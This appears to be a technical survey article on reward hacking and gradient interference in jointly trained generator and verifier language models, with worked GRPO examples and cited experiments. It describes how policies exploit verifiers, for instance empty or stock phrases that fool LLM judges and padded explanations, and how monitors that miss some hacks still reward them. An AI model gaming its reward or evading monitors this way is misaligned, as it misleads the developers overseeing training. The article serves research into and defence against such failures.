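# Reward hacking and gradient interference in jointly trained generator and verifier models

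## Generator, verifier and the ways of training them together

Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when a model earns more reward without the improvement its developers meant the reward to measure. Gradient interference occurs when a model is trained for two objectives at once and an update that improves one worsens the other, because both depend on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Both failures occur when language models learn to solve problems and to judge solutions in the same training process. The generator is the model, or the role a model plays, that produces solutions, and the verifier is the model or role that judges whether a solution is correct.

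A generator writes four solutions to this problem: how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and the 6 multiples of 15 are in both counts, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Solutions A and C answer 46. Solution B does not subtract the overlap and answers 52. Solution D wrongly includes 100 among the multiples of 5 and answers 47. A verifier reads all four and marks each one 1 for accept or 0 for reject, so its verdicts, in order, are (1, 0, 1, 0).

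Training uses these four digits to update the weights so that later solutions look more like A and C. The possible failures depend on where the digits came from and what else depends on those weights.

### Accepted and correct

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this process in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model itself, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The generator is therefore also called the policy during training. The reward is a number that scores the generator's output, and training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the average reward.

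In the simplest case the reward is just the verdict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has a compact notation for this case (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the common name for training against an automatic check). Let $x$ be a problem and $y$ a solution. Let $R(x,y)$ be the verdict, 0 or 1, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the solution is really correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

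$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over problems and over the solutions that the policy writes. This quantity is the probability that the verifier accepts a solution. Correctness, $c$, appears nowhere in it. Where $R=1$ and $c=0$ the verifier has accepted a wrong solution, a false positive, and the objective counts it at full value: if the verifier accepted solution B, B would earn exactly what A earns.

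*Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls each such event a "hack". As a failure of training, reward hacking is a trend rather than a single event. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this trend by comparing the proxy reward used in training with the true objective, which is what the developers want. In that account, reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability onto outputs that score well on the proxy while true quality gets worse. The broader definition, reward gained without the intended improvement, also includes a run whose acceptance rate rises while its real accuracy stays the same.

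### Where verdicts come from

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into three groups. Programmatic (or "symbolic") verifiers are fixed programs such as answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers. Learned verifiers are trained models. Hybrids run a program first and then use a learned judge to assess whatever the program cannot check, such as style or safety.

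For the counting problem, a programmatic verifier needs only one line of code to compare the final answer with 46. It can fail to find that answer, however, because a program that expects digits at the end of the text may reject a solution that ends in "forty-six". *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which hand-written rules handle varied formats badly but are hard to fool, while learned verifiers handle them well but are easier to fool. Some tasks require a learned verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses them because a request with several requirements for format, wording and content has no single reference answer.

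A learned verifier can be a classifier or a generative model. A classifier reads the problem and the solution and outputs a number, such as a 0.9 probability that the solution is correct. A generative verifier writes text before it judges. For solution B, it might write that 33 + 19 counts every multiple of 15 twice, and then give the verdict "incorrect". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) trains such verifiers with next-token prediction, the usual objective for language models. The verifier can then reason step by step, and a developer can sample several analyses of one solution and take the majority verdict. Because a generative verifier has no components that a generator lacks, the same weights can easily do both jobs with different prompts.

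An outside label is a judgement of correctness that does not depend on the weights in training. It can come from the reference answer 46, a unit test, a human grade or a separate frozen model, and it can still be wrong. Suppose Solution C found 20 multiples of 5 by including 100, and 7 multiples of 15 by including 105. The two errors cancel, since 33 + 20 − 7 = 46, and the answer checker accepts the solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to final-answer rewards because flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer, and because many proofs have no final answer to compare. Their first labels came from mathematicians who graded whole proofs.

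### From verdicts to an update: GRPO

The usual way to turn a group of verdicts into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and credits each output with its reward minus that prediction. GRPO replaces the second network's prediction with the average reward of several solutions sampled for the same problem.

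For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ measures how much better its reward is than the group's average. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, write it out in full, here with $\delta$ for a very small constant:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

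With the verdicts (1, 0, 1, 0) the steps are short:

1. The mean is $\mu = 2/4 = 0.5$.
2. The differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5.
3. Each squared difference is 0.25, so their average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sigma = 0.5$.
4. Dividing the differences by $\sigma$ gives the advantages (+1, −1, +1, −1), apart from the negligible effect of $\delta$.

The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. At the first step after sampling, and leaving aside a penalty described below, the update follows the gradient

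$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of solution $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the solution's length in tokens. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. All tokens of a solution have the same advantage because the verdict applies to the whole solution. B's opening, "33 + 19", is correct, but B's advantage of −1 lowers its probability along with that of the wrong final answer. If A opens with the same tokens, its advantage of +1 raises their probability, and the two effects largely cancel.

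The full objective discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio of its current value to its value at sampling time passes a set limit. A penalty term discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

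If the verifier instead accepts all four solutions, the verdicts are (1, 1, 1, 1). The mean is 1, and both the differences from it and $\sigma$ are 0. The constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero, so every advantage is 0. The rewards therefore produce no update, even though their average is at its maximum. The KL term, if present, can still pull the weights back towards the reference. Four rejections also give zero advantages, because in GRPO the rewards update the generator only when the verdicts within a group differ.

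One false positive does a different kind of damage. If the verifier accepts B but still rejects D, the verdicts are (1, 1, 1, 0), the mean is 0.75 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43. A, B and C each get +0.58, and D gets −1.73. Training now reinforces B, which previously got −1, and reinforces A and C only a little over half as strongly as before. Only D is penalized, although its mistake is no worse than B's.

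Published versions of the formula differ in the denominator. If $\sigma$ is calculated with $G-1$ instead of $G$, the ±1 in the example becomes ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division by $\sigma$, which gives ±0.5. Whether to divide by $\sigma$ also affects how much weight each problem gets. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a single accepted solution has an advantage of about 7.9 with the division and about 1 without it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by $\sigma$ favours problems on which nearly all the verdicts agree, while leaving out the division gives less weight to hard problems with a few successes among many failures, from which the model may learn the most.

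### Four arrangements

GRPO's arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the verdicts, but the risks depend on that source. Existing systems can be sorted by whether the generator and verifier share weights and by what supplies the verdicts that train each role.

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier is not trained. Dash and colleagues, for example, use GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight language models from OpenAI, to judge the answers of a smaller model. *RL Tango* (2025) also uses a separate verifier but trains it in alternation with the generator. V1-PairRL, the training method of Singh and colleagues, uses one model for both roles and rewards both according to unit tests. Soft-SVeRL, the self-judging method of Dash and colleagues, rewards the generator according to the model's own verdicts. The last two methods are forms of self-verification, in which one model with one set of weights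 both writes the solution and judges it.

| Arrangement | Shared weights? | What trains the generator | What trains the verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and frozen | No | The frozen verifier's verdicts | Nothing during the run | GPT-OSS as judge (Dash and colleagues) |
| Separate and co-trained | No | The current verifier's verdicts, sometimes with outside labels | Outside labels | *RL Tango* |
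| Shared, with outside labels for both roles | Yes | Outside labels on its solutions | Outside labels on its judgements | V1-PairRL (Singh and colleagues) |
| Shared, with the model's own verdict as reward | Yes | The model's own verdicts | Nothing in the bare form; some systems add labelled examples | Soft-SVeRL (Dash and colleagues) |

In the third row, solution B's reward depends on the reference answer, 46, and not on the verifier's judgment. B's answer doesn't match the reference, so the model in its verifier role earns a reward if it rejects B and none if it accepts B. In the fourth row, the verifier's judgment of B is used as B's reward.

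Some systems do not fit a single row. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to locate objects in satellite and aerial images. Training runs in rounds, and in each round a frozen copy of the previous round's policy acts as verifier. The verifier is separate within a round, but over many rounds the method comes close to a model grading itself, because it needs an outside verifier only at the start. DeepSeekMath-V2 has a separate verifier for its proof generator, but it starts the generator from the verifier's weights and also has the generator assess its own proofs.

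Other methods compute a reward from the model's own outputs without a verifier. *Co-RL* (2026) reviews several. One rewards agreement with the majority answer. In the counting example, where 46 appears twice and 52 and 47 once each, it would give the same rewards as before, (1, 0, 1, 0). Others reward the model's confidence in its own tokens. Like self-verification, all these methods have the weakness that the reward comes from the policy being trained, but they involve no judging ability that training could improve or damage.

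### Why put both roles in one set of weights

The first reason to use one model for both jobs is that a separate verifier needs its own training data and has to run beside the generator whenever there are solutions to judge. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give these demands as their reason for using a single model that answers a question and then scores its own answer. Dash and colleagues add that self-verification remains possible when no stronger outside judge is available, and a larger budget would not necessarily provide one.

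A second reason is that the verifier can train on the generator's current solutions, whose mistakes change as the generator improves. Early in training, the generator may often fail to account for the overlap, as in B; later, that error may disappear and leave mostly mistakes at the boundary, as in D. A verifier trained only on the first kind of mistake is poorly prepared for the second. Singh and colleagues therefore use each batch of solutions both to reward the generator and to train the verifier. This is a good argument for training the two roles at the same time, but a weaker one for sharing weights. A separate verifier, like the one in *RL Tango*, can train on current solutions just as well, though with more compute.

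Developers also want to use the verifier after training. A common way to get better answers from a trained model is to sample several solutions and choose one. Majority voting works when answers are easy to match, as numbers are. But two correct programs may share almost no lines, and on a hard problem, several solutions may contain the same mistake while only one is correct. A model that can judge its own solutions can pick the one it scores highest (best-of-N selection) or compare them in pairs, which Singh and colleagues prefer. More ambitiously, Chen and colleagues hope that training models to judge solutions will also make them better at solving problems.

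### Four ways for the training to fail

Exploiting means finding outputs that a fixed verifier wrongly accepts. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) uses the word this way for image generators that score their own pictures. If a fixed verifier fails to detect missing overlaps, GRPO will make solutions like B more common. A generator can exploit any verifier whose verdicts reward it, so the risk exists in the frozen arrangement, in the co-trained one (between verifier updates) and in the one where the model's own verdict is the reward. Outside labels for both roles prevent the generator from exploiting the learned verifier, but it can still exploit a carelessly written unit test, which is itself a fixed verifier. A related weakness of a frozen verifier is staleness, a loss of accuracy as the generator's outputs move away from those the verifier was built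 to judge.

Rewriting is a change in the verifier's judgements caused by training updates to weights that it shares with the generator. The verdicts on the four solutions can change from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1) even if the solutions stay the same. If the verifier comes to approve nearly every solution, good or bad, the result is always-yes collapse. Rewriting cannot happen in either arrangement with separate models, although a co-trained verifier still changes through its own training. It is most dangerous where the model's own verdict is the reward, because a more lenient verifier then raises the measured reward directly. With outside labels for both roles, the verifier's judgements can still shift, but leniency does not raise the generator's reward.

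Training on the sum of a reward for solving and a reward for judging can reinforce wrong solutions if the model gets enough reward for correctly marking them as wrong. With one point for each part, a wrong solution marked "wrong" scores 0 + 1, the same total as a correct solution mistakenly marked "wrong", which scores 1 + 0. This problem occurs mainly when the generator and verifier share weights and outside labels determine both rewards. It can also occur with a separate verifier if part of the generator's reward comes from assessing its own work, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. When the model's own verdict is the reward, the problem occurs only if there is an additional reward for accurate judging.

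Gradient interference occurs when an update that improves one objective worsens another because both depend on the same weights. If $g_s$ is the gradient that improves solving and $g_v$ the gradient that improves judging, a negative inner product, $g_s\cdot g_v<0$, means that a small enough step along either one worsens the other objective. This can happen without any false positives or a badly designed reward. A developer can restrict each reward to its own part of the output with a token mask, which specifies the tokens each reward may update, but the two parts still run on the same weights, as *MCPDisCo* (2026) points out for agents that alternate between reasoning and calls to software tools. Separate models cannot interfere with each other in this way, but both shared arrangements can, even with flawless outside labels for every solution and judgement.

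## How a policy exploits a verifier that does not change

A frozen verifier applies the same standard throughout training. Its error rate can still rise from under 1% to nearly 100%, because the rate is an average over the solutions the verifier grades, and training changes those solutions.

### Hacking, noise and honest error

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares two reward functions over a set of policies. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average verdict that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_c(\pi)$ for its true accuracy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

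$$J_R(\pi)<J_R(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_c(\pi)>J_c(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward and lowers the accuracy. The pair counts as hackable whether or not any real training run would make that move.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. This result does not carry over to policies that choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if both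 rank all policies in the same order.

By that standard almost every imperfect verifier is hackable, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the standard as too restrictive. Its own definition, as given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), has two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, which here would be the model before reinforcement learning, and the policy that maximises the proxy must do worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% during a run, then falls to 50% while the reward keeps rising to its maximum. The fall is hacking under the 2022 definition but not under the later one, because 50% is still better than the initial 40%.

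Random noise in the verdicts is harmless even by the stricter definition. Let the verifier accept any wrong solution with probability $f$ and reject any correct one with probability $g$, whatever the solution contains. Then

$$J_R=f(1-J_c)+(1-g)J_c=f+(1-f-g)\,J_c.$$

As long as $f+g<1$, the reward rises exactly when accuracy rises, so noise only weakens the signal. With $f=g=0.2$, for example, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the reward by six points. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites experiments in which noise of up to 20% left validation reward within a point of its value under clean training.

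Honest errors, such as the cancelling slips that still reach 46 in the counting problem, are a separate case. If the model made such slips just as often before training, they inflate the reward, but the model has not exploited the verifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) apply this distinction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They measure the share of outputs that follow a pattern, are wrong and pass the judge, and they count the pattern as exploited only when that share is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

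*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares noise with exploitable error on a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers can compute which features of a request determined the decision and score the model on citing exactly those. They trained the same model for 150 steps against this exact score and against several degraded versions of it.

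Training against the exact score raised the true score on unseen programs from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. By the end of training, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, since a long enough list of features is always sufficient. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. A verifier that rewarded completeness without penalising extra features led to the same padding. Random misreading of the citations weakened the training signal but produced no padding, even though the noisiest version had made more errors before training. It had scored the worse of two explanations higher 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check. The sufficiency check's errors all favoured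 citing more features, which the model could easily do. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, but the size of the drop varied too much for a reliable estimate.

### A hard prompt, worked through

Training with a KL penalty has a known optimum, so one can calculate where a given verifier leads without training anything. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, $s(y)$ the verifier's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, the optimal policy is

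$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

Each output's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Consider a hard prompt with three kinds of output, and let $\beta=0.05$:

| Output | Old probability | Score | $e^{s/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.1% | 0.90 | 65,660,000 | 65,660 | 27% |
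| Ordinary wrong answer | 99.8% | 0.20 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 0.02% |
| Hack | 0.1% | 0.95 | 178,482,000 | 178,482 | 73% |

With a pass mark of 0.5, this verifier correctly judges 99.9% of the old model's outputs, which is excellent by the usual measure, but only 27% of the new model's.

The ordinary wrong answers have practically vanished, so the outcome depends on the other two rows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hack})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}\;e^{(0.95-0.90)/0.05}.$$

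The exponential factor is $e^1\approx2.7$. The hack and the correct answer start equally likely, so the hack ends 2.7 times as likely as the correct answer. Suppose instead that the model already solves the prompt 40% of the time and gives ordinary wrong answers 59.9% of the time, leaving 0.1% for the hack. The ratio of hacks to correct answers then starts at 1 to 400, and the hack ends with about 0.7% of the probability. The verifier's accuracy on the old outputs is 99.9% in both cases. Average accuracy mostly reflects wrong answers that are easy to reject, which training removes anyway. The ratio of wrong to right answers among those the verifier accepts on each prompt predicts the damage.

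The same prompt shows what happens as the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from its starting point:

| $\beta$ | Average score | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 28% | 46% |
| 0.08 | 0.89 | 33% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The average score rises throughout, while accuracy rises to about a third and then collapses. This pattern is known as overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of humans because human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.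 The coefficients of these curves varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the curves were predictable, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose that a proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, that a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and that the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$. If true quality varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the true gain cannot exceed

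$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They tested the square-root-of-log form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variance. The practical advice is to let the policy diverge by about $\log(pM)$, because further divergence doesn't improve true quality and increases the risk of overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

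### From the optimum to real training

Most runs stop well before the optimum, and many use little or no KL penalty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* therefore analyses the path of training itself, for a fixed verifier that gives binary verdicts and never rejects a correct solution. Let $p$ now be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Accuracy is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%, accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. In general the reward rises and accuracy falls whenever

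$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards hacks costs more correct answers than the growth in acceptance adds.

Two forces drive $q$. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in weight space that most increase the (log) probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hacked share grows if and only if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

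The second term is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. The first term is positive if whatever separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, learning to finish with a boxed number might help a bare guess more than it helps a full solution. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, the hacked share shrinks.

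In small simulations, the initial share of accepted outputs that were wrong determined the outcome, as it did on the hard prompt. When that share was 10%, reward and accuracy rose together. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the first step.

In the language model test, a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, has to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose earlier digits are wrong, so copying the hint is a hack. The model first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, and then went through 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its outputs, and 2.2% were correct. The hack was deliberately easy, since the prompt supplied it and the training mixture had demonstrated it. But the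 KL-penalised optimum doesn't explain the size of the shift towards hacks. The verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same score, and at that optimum answers with equal scores keep their starting odds, which the demonstrations had set at one to one.

### Weights shared across prompts

Li and colleagues use that property of the optimum as a neutral baseline. An optimal policy filters: it discards rejected answers and keeps the accepted ones in their old proportions. Gradient training departs from the baseline for two reasons. Within one prompt, it favours whichever accepted answer is already more likely. Across prompts, every update lands on weights that all prompts use. (The sharing here is between one generator's prompts, and the verifier is a separate fixed program.)

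A short calculation shows the effect of the sharing. Suppose that the verifier accepts 60% of all outputs. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$, an accepted output has an advantage of $1-0.6=+0.4$ and a rejected one $0-0.6=-0.6$. Suppose also that the model writes a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and that each update to this answer carries over fully to all the others. If a fraction $u$ of prompts accept it, the average push is

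$$0.4u-0.6(1-u)=u-0.6.$$

A wrong answer that the policy repeats across prompts becomes more common if the verifier accepts it on a larger share of prompts than the policy's current pass rate, and dies out if the share is smaller. At a pass rate of 60%, for example, the verifier must accept it on more than 60% of prompts for it to spread. Because the pass rate rises as training succeeds, a hack can become more common early in a run and less common later.

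To test this, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. Each prompt had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted the right product and one wrong answer per prompt, so its false positive rate never changed. They varied only how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training cut that to 2.5% and left the model 97% accurate. When all 64 prompts shared one wrong answer, 16% of accepted answers were wrong after training and the model was 84% accurate.

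That last result varied widely between runs under the default settings, and its average was not clearly above the starting level. Other training methods gave a sharper contrast. With GRPO, the share of wrong answers fell by 10 points when the wrong answer was least shared and rose by 66 when it was most shared. With plain gradient descent and a universally accepted wrong answer, the model eventually gave only that answer. Large step sizes could amplify even isolated hacks, but in every setting where training converged, hacking increased as the wrong answer was more widely shared.

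The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the starting model and trained the copies separately, so that no update could carry over from one prompt to another. Each doubling of the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer added 2.1 points to the hacked share with shared weights, but only 0.2 with separate copies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where every prompt accepted the same wrong answer, using separate copies reduced hacking by 9 points, and the copies stayed 96% accurate.

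This affects which verifier bugs to fix first. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues took a verifier that accepted both kinds of wrong answer and compared two patches that removed equal numbers of false positives. Removing the universal wrong answer led to 8 points more accuracy than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more at a higher learning rate. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% under either patch, so the training curves would not have revealed the difference. All of these results come from a tiny model with two-digit answers and errors planted in advance. It is still untested whether the same measure predicts hacking in large language models.

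### Empty answers and learned judges

An answer with no content is the natural candidate for a universal hack because it fits every prompt equally well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this problem when a training run collapsed. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model, compared each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge consistently rewarded.

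Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses with no real content, some just a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. Two large open models accepted the most effective phrase on roughly 60% to 90% of problems. Leading commercial models generally did better, though one accepted bare punctuation up to a third of the time. Specialised verifiers were generally more robust, but one accepted a blank space on two thirds of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. Giving these judges a reference answer did not protect them, and larger ones were often easier to fool.

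To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on the 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 model solutions cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the test phrases and still agreed closely with human graders. The method depends on knowing what kind of hack to expect.

A judge's flaw does no harm in training unless the policy stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

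$$\text{exposure}=(\text{how often the policy writes the pattern})\times(\text{how often the judge accepts it}).$$

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer. The model almost never wrote these unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers seeded them at varying rates in a short fine-tuning stage. In the main experiment, 12 of 36 runs ended in exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

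A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited its base model, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.933, in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the empty patterns on over 60% of problems, far more often than the base model did.

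Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of responses to those problems, so an accepted response scored well above its group's average and earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Because the advantage is relative to the group, training makes a phrase that passes 60% of the time more common where the average response passes 20% of the time, and less common where the average is 65%.

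Exposure predicts only the first hack. Once one pattern fills most of each group, it raises the group's average reward, and a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it. The patterns also had to be seeded, so the result shows which planted pattern wins but gives little evidence of how often such patterns arise on their own.

A stronger judge narrows the gap between reward and quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training on medical and science questions, where the judge marks each answer against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from a reference panel of other models improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. Even then, the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the judge had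 newly credited, and that share did not fall during training.

### Defences that use only the verifier

A KL penalty restrains correct answers as well as hacks. On the hard prompt, $\beta=0.5$ kept both the hack and the correct answer at 0.4%. In the multiplication experiment, where each prompt had its own wrong answer, the strongest penalty stopped training from suppressing the hacks, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

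Another defence is to check each solution several times and accept it only if every check passes. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a verifier trained on expert annotations of university-level proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, a single check accepted 23% of the wrong ones, and requiring eight checks to pass still let through 15%. If each check had independently accepted a wrong proof with probability 0.23, all eight would have accepted about eight in a million ($0.23^8$).

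The passes are separate samples, but they all read the same proof. Let $f_i$ be the chance that one pass accepts wrong proof $i$. All eight accept it with probability $f_i^8$, and the overall rate is the average of these values:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i^{\,8}\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\Big)^{8}=f^8.$$

The two sides are equal only if every wrong proof is equally likely to fool the verifier, as independent errors would require. If instead 15% of wrong proofs fool the verifier every time and the rest fool it about 9% of the time, a single pass accepts 23% on average and all eight passes accept 15%, as observed. Correct proofs show the same dependence. A single pass accepted 81% of them and all eight passes accepted 79%, whereas independent errors would have left only 19% after eight passes.

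Requiring a unanimous verdict therefore removes chance acceptances of wrong proofs while rejecting a small number of correct ones, but it leaves the verifier's systematic errors. Kong and colleagues use it to grade a benchmark, where no model is trained against the verdicts. As a training reward, it would give full credit to exactly those wrong proofs that every pass accepts. Voting has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote among a judge's repeated verdicts did not reliably stop empty answers and sometimes let more of them through.

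*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a general limit on defences that use only the training record. Two worlds can have the same verifier and the same policy even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients are also the same. No monitor that relies on this record can distinguish the two worlds, and no correction computed from it can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. More verdicts from the same verifier do not help. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about correctness, so a defence can succeed by using other knowledge.

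### Defences that add a second judgement

A monitor is a second check that looks specifically for hacks. Training can then penalise the outputs it flags or screen them out, which means dropping them before the update. The choice matters when the monitor misses some. Take a group of eight outputs on a hard prompt: five honest failures with reward 0, and three hacks that the verifier accepts with reward 1. The monitor catches two of the three. GRPO's arithmetic gives the following advantages:

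| Treatment of flagged hacks | Missed hack | Each flagged hack | Sum over hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | +3.87 |
| Screened out | +2.24 | none | +2.24 |
| Penalty of 1 (reward becomes 0) | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.89 |
| Penalty of 2 (reward becomes −1) | +1.88 | −1.46 | −1.04 |

Screening leaves the missed hack as the only success in a smaller group, so its advantage grows and no other sample discourages hacking. A penalty that only cancels the reward still reinforces hacking on balance. In this group, only the larger penalty discourages it. More generally, if a monitor catches a fraction $m$ of hacks and rarely flags anything else, the penalty must exceed $1/m$ times the reward for a hack to score lower on average than an honest failure.

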